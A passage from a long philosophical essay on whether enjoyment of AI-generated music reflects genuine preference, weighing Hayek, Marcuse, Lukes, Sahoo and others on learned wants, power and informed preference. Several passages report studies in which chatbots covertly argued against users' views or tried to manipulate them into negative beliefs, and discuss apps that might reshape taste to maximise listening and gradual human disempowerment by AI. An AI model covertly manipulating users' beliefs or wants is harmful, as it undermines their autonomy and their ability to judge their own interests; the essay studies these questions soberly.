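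Friedrich Hayek answered in a short 1961 essay, which DiLorenzo reprints in *Hayek for the 21st Century* (2025). He accepted Galbraith's premise, writing that our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex and that we learn all the others from the people around us. But he argued that if learned wants were therefore unimportant, the whole cultural achievement of humanity would be unimportant too. Nobody would want literature if nobody had produced any. Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him, and schools deliberately teach children such tastes, sometimes employing writers to do it.

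Hayek also doubted that persuasion works only on people whose basic needs have been met. He recalled Europeans who went hungry to keep up a respectable appearance.

DiLorenzo calls the essay a "complete demolition" of Galbraith's system. It does refute the inference that a want is unimportant because it is not original, which Galbraith plainly makes. It also weakens any critique of popular music that relies on the same inference. The listener learned to like AI songs, but Adorno also learned to like Beethoven, from paid teachers.

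Part of Galbraith's argument still holds, though. Satisfying a person's want doesn't prove that they have gained anything if someone else created the want. A smoker who craves a cigarette and gets one is roughly back where a non-smoker started, while a reader who has learned to want novels and gets them has something that a person who never learned to read them lacks. Both wants came from outside, so their origin can't explain the difference. A learned want benefits a person only if having it and satisfying it leaves them better off than never having it. Hayek's example works because most people already think the want for literature does this, but he gives no reason to think that every learned want does.

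### A seller who can watch the listener

Hayek's reply also depends on the claim that no producer can determine what a particular consumer will want. Producers all try to influence consumers, he wrote, but their efforts are uncoordinated and make up only one part of the environment that shapes people's tastes. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what a particular consumer wants.

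In 1961 Friedrich Hayek had good reason to think that producers couldn't determine what consumers wanted. An advertiser sent everyone the same jingle and learned months later, from sales figures, whether it had worked. Even music publishers could not predict which songs would succeed, despite promoting them heavily. Milton Friedman later argued that John Kenneth Galbraith's main hypotheses about the industrial system failed when economists tested them.

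But suppose the listener's app records every skip and replay, generates several variants of each song and keeps whichever holds this listener longest. Rothenberg compares a person's choice to an arrow and what they want to its target. Good information improves their aim, but persuasion moves the target. The app could hold the listener's attention by finding songs that suit their taste, or by gradually shifting their taste towards songs that are cheap to make and easy to replay. The company would see the same rise in listening time either way, and might not know or care which had happened.

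Hayek relied on two safeguards against a powerful producer, and both are weaker with music apps. One was competition. The listener can switch to another app, but if every app selects whatever keeps people listening longest, the new one may work the same way. The other was the example of other people, which Hayek thought would soon offset the pressure of any single producer. This depends on people hearing what their neighbours play, so it works less well if the app makes songs for one listener alone or decides which of the neighbours' favourites that listener comes across.

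Frederic Benham, an economist who taught alongside Hayek in London, wrote in 1938 that a monarch is still a monarch even if his slaves advise and cajole him. That is true of a monarch with many advisers, but it is more doubtful if one adviser controls most of what he hears and can test each piece of advice on him beforehand.

So Hayek's own concession shows why his reply does not automatically cover a seller who optimises for each person's responses. But the concession concerns a producer who can *determine* wants, and influence can be weaker than that. An app that makes a listener slightly fonder of choruses does no more than a radio station did. How far such systems can move people's tastes is a question for experiments, including those on social media, not for the argument about literature.

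### Whose taste sets the standard

Critics often reply that some culture is better, whatever people choose. The American sociologist Herbert Gans, in *Popular Culture and High Culture* (1974), asks who should judge this and by what standards. He describes several "taste cultures" in the United States, including high, upper-middle, lower-middle and low culture, and others based on age and ethnicity. According to Thompson's *Herbert J. Gans* (2022), Gans held that these cultures were of equal worth and that everyone had a right to the culture they preferred.

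People can have a right to the culture they prefer even if some culture is better than other culture. Hutt defended that right while despising popular taste. Gans's claim that different tastes have equal worth is bolder and harder to prove, but it answers a different complaint, which is that critics treat one group's taste as the standard for everyone. Someone who calls a listener's songs rubbish but accepts the listener's freedom to enjoy them still does this, as do some people on both sides of the quarrel over AI "slop".

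In *Distinction* (1979), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu gave a reason to distrust such standards. He surveyed about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s and found that their musical tastes followed social class. Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* appealed mainly to groups such as university teachers and artists, and "The Blue Danube" to manual workers, shopkeepers and clerks. Bourdieu argued that a taste for difficult art shows that a person had the upbringing and schooling to acquire it, and so helps to keep the classes apart. In *Taste/Taste Culture*, Ollivier and Fridman similarly describe taste as part of how people sort one another into categories of unequal value and signal which group they belong to.

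Bourdieu's account explains why educated people might sincerely mistake their own habits for good judgement. It doesn't show that Bach is no better than Johann Strauss, since a work that snobs favour can still be a masterpiece. Defenders of popular choice also can't easily rely on Bourdieu, because he thought that working-class people had learned to like what their means allowed, which makes their taste an adaptive preference. He also argued that market competition makes culture more uniform, a view that Reason magazine calls unconvincing and contrasts with the work of the American economist Tyler Cowen.

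Cowen's *In Praise of Commercial Culture* (1998) argues that markets have been good for the arts. Shakespeare and Mozart were popular in their own time, and Beethoven's early popularity helped to make his later, less accessible music possible. The Beethoven example is a reply to Adorno, who used him to show what the market could not produce. Hill's *Book Review* summarises Cowen as saying that Beethoven, Chuck Berry and Snoop Dogg are complements, not substitutes, for a society and for a single fan.

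Cowen also tries to explain why so many people believe that culture is declining. In a passage quoted on the podcast The New Bazaar, he writes that pessimism "appeals to immediate observation", because market forces eventually change any particular art form. Fans of big-band swing can watch it fade, while the music that will replace it may not exist yet. A writer for Econlib who once thought Cowen "mostly crazy" came to believe that consumers are steadily better off, because they keep everything they had and add more.

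This is the revealed-preference argument again, and it is convincing under the same condition, that a company can store and copy the work. Cowen also draws his examples from what survived, so they show that commerce and great art are compatible, but not what else people might have made under other arrangements.

### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill tried to rank pleasures without simply imposing his own taste. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed that one pleasure is better than another if all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer it, regardless of whether they feel morally obliged to. On the standard reading, people decidedly prefer a pleasure if they would choose any amount of it, however small, over any amount of the other.

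Mill's test is closer to consumer sovereignty than it first appears, because it relies on people's preferences and adds only that they must know what they are choosing between. It could even count against the critics, because Adorno knew Beethoven thoroughly but jazz poorly. Mill would have had reason to reject him as a judge between the two and to consult someone like Berendt instead.

Letting people who know both high and popular culture judge between them still invites the elitism charge, largely because those judges will be mostly educated and comfortably off. Most people who know Beethoven's quartets have also heard hit songs, but few fans of hit songs have had the time or training to get to know the quartets. The judges have also put years into learning to enjoy the quartets, so they have a motive to say the effort was worthwhile.

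Mill ranked pleasures by the preferences of people who know both kinds, but his account of those who choose the lower kind weakens this test. He admitted that many people who once enjoyed higher pleasures later take to lower ones, but said they don't deliberately prefer them. He thought they had lost access to the higher pleasures or the capacity to enjoy them. That is surely true of some people, such as those whose work leaves them exhausted. But if choosing the lower pleasure is itself evidence of lost capacity, no one's choice can ever count against the higher one. Mill would need some independent sign of lost capacity, such as no longer being able to follow a piece one used to follow.

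The test may also settle very little if it is applied strictly. Few people who love both Schubert and the Beatles would give up every Beatles song for one song by Schubert, or the other way round. They want both, as one would expect from Cowen's account.

Even when Mill's judges agree that one pleasure is better than another, they have no right to overrule people who prefer the other. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill defended each individual's sovereignty over their own life. He could therefore believe that some pleasures are better and still leave people free to choose the worse ones, so he is open to the charge of elitism but not paternalism. Desmarais-Tremblay argues that Hutt based the idea of consumers' sovereignty on Mill's defence of individual sovereignty.

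By Mill's standard, a listener who knows both human recordings and AI songs well is a better-qualified judge than a critic who refuses to listen to AI songs. A child who grows up hearing only AI songs would not be qualified, and if enough children grew up this way, there might eventually be no qualified judges left.

### Cowen on disempowerment

Cowen replied to Kulveit and colleagues' paper in February 2025 with *Gradual Empowerment?*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He called the paper's argument one of the smarter ones he had seen but was far from convinced. His reply is about power and doesn't mention taste or listeners, but it supports the view that people can look after themselves.

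He asks, "When were humans ever in control to begin with?" and forecasts "checks and balances forever". He expects AI to be fairly decentralised, since people were already cloning the Chinese model DeepSeek for very small sums, and he expects many humans to own some of it. He also points out that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society that coordinates against them, but this hardly ever happens, except to extreme criminals, because people don't collude enough. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humans either, least of all between the United States and China.

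This is a good reply to anyone who imagines a conspiracy of machines. If many companies and hobbyists run song generators, none of them can decide alone what a listener hears, and a listener who dislikes one generator can find another. Cowen's opening question is also fair, since no ordinary person ever steered popular music.

But the cultural part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't assume that companies collude or that people once controlled their culture. Competing companies could end culture's dependence on human hosts without agreeing to do so. Rival song generators could converge on whatever keeps people listening, much as Tin Pan Alley's publishers converged on a formula that sold. Checks and balances stop one party from dominating the others, but they don't ensure that competition rewards what is good for the audience.

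### The exceptions its holders accept

Almost everyone who trusts people's choices makes some exceptions. Rothenberg sets out the usual ones and argues that most of them follow from consumer sovereignty itself, because a choice can fail to express what the person wants.

Deception is the clearest case. If the app tells the listener that a song is by a struggling young singer when a machine made it, the listener has not chosen what they think they have chosen. Missing information is a similar case, because the listener might choose differently if they knew that a record company had paid for a song's place in the queue. Requiring the app to disclose such things does not override anyone's taste. How much a company should have to disclose is less clear, and Rothenberg admits that the principle leaves ample room for disagreement.

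Children are an exception because they don't yet know what they want, so adults choose for them. Rothenberg extends the same reasoning to addicts, who may be unable to resist a craving even when they know it conflicts with everything else they care about. He notes that many ordinary people have milder conflicts of this kind. The exception could then cover nearly everyone, since almost anyone's choice might count as a symptom of inner conflict. In practice, he writes, American governments have hardly ever intervened on this ground alone, and when they seem to, as with censorship, the policy is controversial.

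Choices can also affect other people. Consumer sovereignty doesn't entitle a listener to keep the neighbours awake by playing AI songs at three in the morning. The musicians who lose work are a harder case. Rothenberg counts only direct effects on others, not those that come through changes in market prices. By that standard, a trumpeter's loss of his audience to AI music doesn't count, because he has lost to a competitor, as a candle-maker loses to an electric company. If a town loses a place where people met and danced, that looks more like a direct effect, though it would still have to be shown that the listeners' choices caused it.

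Rothenberg also warns about rules justified as protecting the public. Licensing began with doctors, whose patients can't judge their competence in advance and may die of a mistake. It then spread to barbers, photographers and dry cleaners, who profited from limiting the number of competitors. If musicians asked the state to license song generators for the listener's own good, a defender of consumer sovereignty would ask whether the rule would protect listeners from serious harm they couldn't foresee or protect musicians from competition.

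## The view that enjoyment can be part of the harm

Defenders of popular choice count the listener's enjoyment in the music's favour, unless someone has deceived the listener or the music harms other people. Critics in Adorno's tradition think enjoyment can count against it, because when a culture keeps people in a bad situation by making it pleasant, their pleasure prolongs the harm. A person in a miserable job, for example, may enjoy the evening drink that makes it bearable, and might have left years ago without it. It is hard to know when this is happening, particularly if the person says that everything is fine.

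### False needs

The German-American philosopher Herbert Marcuse was a colleague of Adorno and Horkheimer. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he calls needs false if they are imposed on people by particular social interests and perpetuate "toil, aggressiveness, misery, and injustice". He counts most needs to relax, have fun and follow advertisements as false. He grants that satisfying them may be very pleasant, but argues that contented people can lose the ability to see what is wrong with their society, and so the chance to change it. He calls the result "euphoria in unhappiness". He accepts only vital needs, such as food, clothing and housing, without qualification.

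This definition covers both where a need comes from and what it does, which partly protects it from Hayek's reply to Galbraith. Marcuse can agree that a learned want may be valuable, because a taste for Jane Austen is false only if it also helps to keep people in toil or misery. Those people may be someone other than the reader, since Marcuse mentions people whose misery makes another person's satisfaction possible.

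It also makes Marcuse's claim partly testable. Suppose the listener works in a warehouse, and the music makes the shifts tolerable enough that nobody asks for better pay. Researchers could compare that warehouse with a similar one without music. Marcuse doesn't propose such a test, and he tends to treat apparent counter-evidence as confirmation. When people take up the imposed needs spontaneously, he says this only shows how well the controls work. To the objection that he overrates the media, he replies that the conditioning began long before radio and television. That may be true, but it replaces a claim about broadcasting with one about the whole of society, which is much harder to check.

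Marcuse asks who should decide which needs are false, and answers that individuals must decide for themselves, "but only in the last analysis", once they are free to give their own answer. He thinks their answer is not really theirs while others indoctrinate and manipulate them, but that no tribunal may decide for them in the meantime.

Marcuse thus rules out the most obvious kind of paternalism, but he leaves nobody, whether listener or committee, able to certify that the need for these songs is true. He is nevertheless confident that most such needs are false. He admits he finds it hard to see how dominated people could create the conditions of their own freedom. His opposition to tribunals was also less firm than it sounds, since a year later, in the essay *Repressive Tolerance*, he argued for withdrawing tolerance from right-wing movements.

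Marcuse also doesn't explain how anyone could tell that people had become free to answer. He says that liberation always replaces one system of conditioning with another, so freedom can't mean the absence of influence. In the introduction to *One-Dimensional Man*, he says that he will waver between "two contradictory hypotheses": that advanced industrial society can hold back any fundamental change, and that some forces could break it open. He is candid about this, but it means that neither lasting calm nor a revolt would count as evidence against the book.

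### Power that leaves no grievance

The British political theorist Steven Lukes developed a more careful version of the idea while criticizing two earlier ways of studying power. In the 1950s Robert Dahl had studied who ran New Haven by looking at which side won its open political disputes. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that powerful people can also prevent a complaint from becoming a dispute. They still thought a researcher had to find a complaint, even if people voiced it only in private. If everyone acquiesced, they wrote, no one could determine empirically whether the consensus was genuine, and the problem might be one for philosophers.

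Lukes, in *Power* (1974), argued that this leaves out what he called the third dimension of power, the shaping of people's wants so that no grievance arises. One person can have power over another by making him do what he doesn't want to do, but also by influencing "his very wants". Lukes thought this happens in mundane ways, through upbringing, the mass media and control of information. He found evidence in Dahl's own book, where Dahl says that leaders shape preferences as well as respond to them.

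Lukes holds that institutions and habits can keep issues out of politics without any individual choosing to do so. Likewise, the engineers behind the listener's app might intend only to increase listening time and have no opinion about what the listener ought to want.

Lukes rightly says that treating the absence of grievance as genuine consensus rules out manipulated consensus by definition. But assuming that contented people have been manipulated would be just as arbitrary. In *Community Power and Political Theory* (1963), the political scientist Nelson Polsby had already attacked theorists who seemed to do this. He objected that if analysts may assign a class its "real" interests, they can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever the members disagree with them.

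Polsby also doubted that anyone could study issues that never arise, since every town has an endless number of them. The listener has not complained about the lack of a local brass band or of Mongolian throat singing. A critic who thinks power explains the silence about the brass band needs a reason for choosing that silence over the other.

Lukes accepted the burden of proof, writing that claims about real interests must rest on "empirically supportable and refutable hypotheses". The researcher has to show how the power over people operates and what they would want if it were relaxed. Lukes also held that it is up to people to identify their own real interests, by choosing with relative autonomy and independently of that power. This condition is weaker than Marcuse's because it requires removing only one particular influence, so people can meet it while friends, teachers and neighbours still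 influence them.

One of Lukes's main examples was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago introduced pollution controls in 1949, but Gary, which depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, waited until 1962. The company hardly needed to say anything, because people in Gary anticipated how it would react. East Chicago gives some idea of what Gary might have done if one employer had been less dominant. Lukes also thought it safe to assume that people would rather not be poisoned, at least if they could have clean air without losing their jobs.

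John Gaventa made a longer attempt in *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), a study of the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. A British-owned company had bought most of the land there in the late nineteenth century. The residents stayed poor while coal left the valley, and for long periods they hardly protested. Gaventa asked whether they accepted this arrangement or power had produced their silence.

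He turned to history because asking residents if they were content couldn't settle the question. He traced how the company had acquired the land and come to control jobs and houses, and how earlier challenges had failed, including the miners' struggles of the 1930s. Then he looked at periods when the balance of power shifted. In the early 1970s, as residents gained outside allies and organizations of their own, more of them began to protest about strip mining and who owned the land. If they had been satisfied all along, a little support probably wouldn't have brought out so many complaints.

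Gaventa's evidence is good against the idea that the residents' silence meant consent, but it less clearly shows that the company had shaped what they wanted. People who can lose both job and home by complaining have a strong reason to keep quiet, even if they know exactly what they want. James Scott later made this objection more generally, arguing that dominated people often act content in public and complain among themselves.

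The listener has no landlord to fear and can criticize the songs freely, so fear wouldn't explain their silence. A more serious possibility is that the app has shaped what the listener wants, but the listener may also simply like the music. Relaxing the app's power might mean switching off autoplay, or moving for a few months to an app that doesn't adapt its songs to each user. If the listener then lost interest in AI songs, Lukes's theory would have some support.

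If the listener still wanted them, a critic could say either that the want was genuine or that the damage had lasted. Damage sometimes does last, as with a smoker who still craves cigarettes in a place where nobody sells them. But unless the critic says in advance how long the effect should last and what would count as its absence, Polsby's objection applies again. Gaventa and Crenson had an easier task in one respect, because few people dispute that wages, land and clean air are in people's interests, whereas a taste in music may harm nobody even if power has shaped it.

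### A culture that supplies its own standards

Sahoo thinks the problem is worse with AI-made culture than with economic or political power. People who lose their place in the economy notice because they can't find work or afford what they need. Voters can notice that their votes no longer change anything. In both cases they compare what they have with what they want. But people get many of their wants from culture, along with their sense of what is beautiful and what is worth resisting. If AI gradually changes these, people may experience it as a change of taste and never feel a loss. Sahoo calls this the reflexivity problem.

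AI companions, therapists and debating partners could make this harm harder to notice. People often work out what they value by arguing with one another. A listener might realize that their songs had become repetitive only when a friend complained about them. A listener who mostly discusses music with a chatbot that learned from the same songs might never hear that complaint.

Unlike Marcuse's theory, Sahoo's doesn't require a ruling interest that benefits from people's contentment. This makes it easier to accept for readers who reject Marcuse's politics, but it also means investigators can't find evidence for the theory by identifying who benefits.

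Sahoo claims that cultural drift "may never" cause people to feel a loss, which is plausible. Sahoo also makes the bolder claim that people can't recognize cultural disempowerment at all, even in principle. For that to be true, all of their standards would have to shift together. But a listener can still judge new music against a grandmother's songs, perhaps a church choir, and the millions of older recordings on the same app. Sahoo treats AI's speed as making capture more dangerous, and in some ways it does. But after a change that takes ten years, most people who remember the earlier culture are still alive, so the change should be easier to notice than a drift over several generations.

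The changes in Sahoo's own case studies may well be harmful, but they weren't concealed, since people noticed them. Bing's Sydney persona alarmed a newspaper columnist, who wrote about it within days. People have complained about social media algorithms for years. Sahoo also describes Indigenous communities who find that AI systems neither represent nor support their traditions. Any list of known cases is bound to leave out concealed ones, so this list can't be evidence for concealment.

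Because Sahoo's definition of memetic capture includes concealment, no community could confirm that it had been captured. A better definition would rest on the displacement of human activity and treat concealment as a separate hypothesis. Sahoo's index could measure the displacement, and researchers could survey people about how much of their culture they believe machines make and select. If people greatly underestimated the share, that would be a form of concealment that can be checked, though it would not prove harm.

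Sahoo wants to consult citizens' assemblies before any new kind of cultural AI is released. This resembles Lukes's test, because it uses people's judgement before the release as a proxy for what they would want without the AI's influence. But people also object to new things because they are unfamiliar. Many respectable Americans would have voted against jazz in 1920, and it isn't obvious that they judged it more freely than their grandchildren did.

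Sahoo also concedes that communities may legitimately choose AI culture that speeds up their disempowerment, and that policy must respect that choice. This is hard to reconcile with the bold form of the concealment claim, which implies that after the first few years of AI culture nobody could tell a legitimate choice from a captured one.

### Why the theorist should be exempt

If culture forms everyone's judgement, it has also formed the theorist's. Marcuse, Lukes and Sahoo therefore need to explain how a theorist can see what a contented listener can't.

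One possible explanation is that the theorist has had an unusual life. Adorno and Marcuse grew up in Europe before they encountered American radio, so they could compare it with what they had known before. In his essay *Free Time* (1969), Adorno says that he has no hobbies, because making music, listening and reading are too important to him to be called that. He acknowledges that such a life is a privilege, involving both luck and guilt. But privilege can also make a critic less perceptive. In the same essay, Adorno says that dozing in blazing sunshine to get a tan is "not at all enjoyable" and impoverishes the mind. Many sunbathers would disagree, and he offers no reason to prefer his experience to theirs.

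A more modest account is that power never completely controls how anyone thinks. Lukes says that power can prevent people from having grievances "to whatever degree", which allows for partial awareness and explains how anyone could write a book like his. The listener may be partly aware too, so a critic can't dismiss what the listener reports merely because the listener has been influenced. Any doubt this influence casts on the listener's testimony also applies to the critic's. Critics also have an incentive to find harm, since few academics have built a reputation by finding that people's enjoyment is harmless.

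A theorist doesn't need to be exempt from the influence they describe if other people can check the evidence for their conclusion. A colour-blind person, for example, can learn from a test chart that they are missing distinctions other people see. Crenson could support his conclusion about Gary by comparing the dates on which two cities acted against air pollution, but Marcuse's diagnosis depends much more on the reader trusting him.

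Even with a good method, someone has to judge when people have become independent enough for their answer to count. Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power* (2013) quotes the political theorist David West's objection that Lukes's analysis seems to sustain the perspective from which people justify paternalistic interventions. The worry is that the observer's authority replaces the power the observer has exposed. Lukes can reply that he leaves the final judgement to the people themselves, but an observer who keeps deciding that they aren't ready to give it has the same power as one who overrules them.

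### When enjoyment is evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes it possible to say how much a listener's enjoyment should count. For harm and enjoyment it reads:

P(harm | enjoyment) = P(enjoyment | harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(enjoyment)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that the music is harmful given that the listener enjoys it. P(enjoyment) is the overall probability that the listener enjoys the music, whether or not it is harmful.

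Suppose a critic begins by thinking there is a 30% chance that the music is harmful, and a 95% chance that the listener would enjoy it if it were harmless. The result then depends on how likely enjoyment is if the music is harmful:

| Chance of enjoyment if the music is harmful | Chance of harm if the listener enjoys it | Chance of harm if the listener doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 90% | 29% | 46% |
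| 95% | 30% | 30% |
| 100% | 31% | 0% |

With the 90% figure, the probability is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for harmful music that the listener enjoys and 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665 for harmless music that the listener enjoys. Dividing 0.27 by the total of 0.935 gives 29%, so knowing that the listener enjoys the music lowers the estimated chance of harm by about one percentage point. With the 50% figure, the estimate falls substantially, to 18%.

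A critic who says that people would enjoy harmful music just as often as harmless music is using the 95% figure. This is consistent and may be correct, but it means the listener's enjoyment can't support the critic's theory. Enjoyment would support the theory only if it were *more* likely when the music is harmful. Even then, with these numbers, it could raise the chance of harm only from 30% to 31%. The increase would be that large only if the theory made enjoyment certain, and one bored listener would then refute it.

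Under Bayes' rule, a critic also cannot count both a listener's enjoyment and a listener's complaint as evidence of harm. The probability of harm before the listener responds is the average of the probabilities after each possible response, weighted by how likely each response is. If a complaint would raise that probability, enjoyment must lower it, though perhaps only slightly.

How much enjoyment tells us about whether music is good or bad for a listener depends partly on how the music reached them. Foot-binding hurt, so a report that someone enjoyed it would have been surprising and informative. But if an app tries out thousands of songs and keeps those people enjoy, nearly everything left will be enjoyable whether or not it is good for them, so enjoyment is poor evidence of either benefit or harm. This is also a problem for defenders of popular choice, because they can't rely on the listener's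 pleasure to show that the app does no harm.

Adding more happy listeners helps less than one might expect. Suppose 20 listeners all enjoyed the music and their reactions were independent. Using the figures above, the chance of harm would fall to 13% in the 90% case, but it would be 35% if the true figure were 96%. Nobody knows these probabilities to within a few percentage points. The listeners' reactions also may not be independent if the same app has shaped all of them.

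The theory that enjoyment can be part of the harm is compatible with people enjoying themselves, but that alone doesn't make it unfalsifiable. People with high blood pressure usually feel fine, but doctors can measure blood pressure without relying on how the patient feels, and they have good evidence linking high blood pressure to strokes. A critic of culture similarly needs an observation that would be likely if the harm were real and unlikely if it weren't.

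### A royal wedding and a quiet chatbot

Adorno's *Free Time* describes a study whose findings went against his expectations. In 1966 Princess Beatrix of the Netherlands married the German diplomat Claus von Amsberg, and the German media covered the wedding relentlessly. The Frankfurt Institute for Social Research, which Adorno directed, interviewed members of the public about it. The researchers expected people to take the wedding as seriously as the media had. They also expected to find what Adorno calls personalization, an exaggerated interest in individuals that compensates for how little individuals count in modern society.

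Interviewers first asked people for their immediate reactions and then, as a control, what political importance the wedding had. People had enjoyed it as a unique event, much as Adorno's theory predicted. But many were realistic and critical when answering the political questions. Adorno describes this as a split consciousness and admits that the researchers' expectations had been "too simplistic". He concludes that people accept what the culture industry offers with a kind of reservation, and perhaps don't quite believe in it.

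This concession shows that evidence could change Adorno's mind. But the finding is weaker than its reputation, because he had made only a "passing inspection" of the material after the institute postponed the full analysis, and he gives no proportions. The political questions may have prompted some of the scepticism, since someone who has never thought about a wedding's political importance will probably say it has little. Still, people whom the media had completely taken in should have found the question harder.

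Adorno then uses his theory to explain the result, saying that some resistance was to be expected because a society full of contradictions can't completely integrate people's minds. He had not expected it before the interviews, however. The result counts against the claim that enjoyment shows people have lost their critical judgement, because many of these viewers enjoyed the coverage and also judged it critically. The interviews don't test whether the coverage harmed anyone, since viewers can see through a broadcast and still spend their evenings on it.

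Adorno had already been moving in this direction in *Transparencies on Film*, from the same collection. There he accepts that the message a film company intends may not be the one that affects the audience, and says that research on this gap should have priority. He thinks young couples kissing openly in the streets of Catholic Rome had learned to do so from films whose official moral was against it. But a few pages later he says that audiences want their consciousness to change, "deep down, unadmittedly". He gives no evidence for this, and it is hard to imagine what audiences could do to prove him wrong.

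Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence more directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

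After eight weeks, the covert chatbot had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Comparing groups can reveal influence that the people affected don't notice, so the researchers could have detected a large covert effect even if no participant was aware of any persuasion.

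The result counts against the idea that a machine can easily change people's views without their noticing. It also fits with *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. The experiment is better evidence about covert persuasion, because that might be working in the real world without anyone having measured it.

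But the listener's case differs from the experiment. The covert chatbot could act only when the policy came up, while the app plays songs for hours every day. The participants had many other sources of information about the economy, which is the protection Hayek relied on. The chatbot also argued against what people already believed, whereas a culture that harms people pleasantly would more likely build on something they already want. In *Free Time*, Adorno gives the example of camping. Young people first slept outdoors to escape their families and convention, and companies later sold tents to people with the same longing. He says businesses could not have created the demand from nothing, but they could extend it and profit from it.

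Open persuasion has a much larger immediate effect, but that effect may not last. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI moved people's opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately after a conversation, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted the same people again in September. Anyone who claims that AI is reshaping what people want would have to show that the effects of repeated exposure add up to a more lasting change.

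Researchers have also run something like a small version of Lukes's test by exposing the influence while it happens. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot tried to manipulate people into a negative belief on one of eight topics. People who received no warning moved 15.3 points towards the belief on a 100-point scale, while those who had the tactics pointed out to them during the conversation moved 3.3 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intention to persuade made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues studied, although a simple label made little difference.

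Much of the influence in these experiments therefore depended on people not recognizing it, as Lukes would predict. But a warning also influences people, because it can make them suspicious of sound arguments as well as manipulative ones. The opinion they hold after a warning therefore isn't necessarily the one they would have reached without the chatbot.

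## The view that a person's own considered judgement is the test

Many philosophers and economists, and more recently some AI researchers, think the test of what is good for a person is that person's own considered judgement, such as their decision about which opinions to keep after learning that a chatbot has been manipulating them. On this view, people can be wrong about what they want, but only by their own standards. A critic who says that AI songs are bad for a listener who enjoys them may therefore be right, provided that the listener would agree after thinking it over. If the listener has thought it over and still disagrees, the critic has to defer to the listener. How well this test works depends on what "thinking it over" includes and who arranges it.

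### Wanting to want something

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished two levels of desire in a 1971 essay, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as play another song. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire, or to be rid of it. Frankfurt imagined two drug addicts with the same craving. One hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to stop, but he always gives in. The other is glad to be addicted and would try to revive the craving if it faded. They behave the same way, but only the first acts against his own will.

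Suppose three people each listen to AI songs for four hours a day. One wishes they spent the time practising the guitar, another considers the time well spent, and the third has never thought about it. Their listening records are the same. Frankfurt's distinction between having a desire and wanting to have it lets a critic complain on behalf of the first person without judging the songs. The same complaint would apply if that person couldn't stop listening to Beethoven quartets.

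It is less clear why the second-order desire should win. A man whose parents taught him that pop music is vulgar may love it and wish he didn't. His wish is a second-order desire, but it is also the snobbery he learned at home, and a friend might sensibly tell him to ignore it. He could ask himself whether he wants to keep this wish, but his answer would need a justification too. Scanlon observes that in later articles Frankfurt considers how a person's higher-order desires relate to one another, and whether the person identifies wholeheartedly with some of them. Wholeheartedness ends the regress, since a wholehearted person has no doubts left to settle. But a listener whom the app had completely won over would also be wholehearted. Frankfurt's test identifies people who are at odds with themselves, so it would miss the people Marcuse was worried about, who feel no such conflict.

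### A better-informed self

Another way to question a contented person's wants is to look for mistaken beliefs behind them. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi defines informed preferences as those a person would have if they had all the relevant information and made full use of it. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for medicine B because he wrongly thinks it works better than medicine A. Harsanyi says A is in Ron's interest because Ron himself would prefer it if he knew the medical facts.

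The philosopher Peter Railton (1986) describes a similar case in *Moral Realism*. Lonnie, a homesick traveller with an upset stomach, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that clear liquids would do him more good. Railton concludes that a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

Harsanyi leaves more to the individual than these medical cases suggest. He says the only way to find out whether a drug addict would be better off without the drug is to get the addict's own careful judgement. If the addict weighs the facts and decides to keep taking it, Harsanyi says, others must accept that. He also mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred thinking in torment to not thinking clearly.

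Harsanyi also excludes what he calls spurious preferences, including those that people talk themselves into because they seem fashionable or sophisticated. On this view, a snob who has persuaded herself that she loves Schoenberg gains nothing from another evening of his music. But Harsanyi admits that such people may no longer know what they really prefer, and he doesn't explain how to tell a pretended taste from an acquired one. Without that distinction, a reader of Bourdieu could call almost any taste spurious.

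*Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for favouring informed preferences over actual ones lead to the conclusion that happiness is what ultimately matters. The listener's enjoyment would then be important evidence again. Harsanyi resists this conclusion on the grounds that people don't want to live in a fool's paradise. They want actual love and success, even if they could never tell the difference.

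Information helps Ron and Lonnie because each already wants to get well. A listener who learns how the app picks its songs may want different music, but has no earlier goal that the new music serves better. The philosopher David Enoch makes a related objection. It makes sense to clean a watch to make it more accurate, because the correct time doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's desires are what make things good for that person, better-informed desires have no independent answer to get closer to. Enoch suspects that philosophers improve the desires until they produce answers the philosophers already believed.

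Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies by describing an ice cream test. A careful tester cleans the taster's palate between flavours, makes sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and varies the order. These precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and they don't require the tester to have an opinion about which flavour the taster should prefer. Sobel argues that informed desires similarly have authority because they respond to what an option is really like. An uninformed desire is, in a sense, for the option as the person falsely imagines it.

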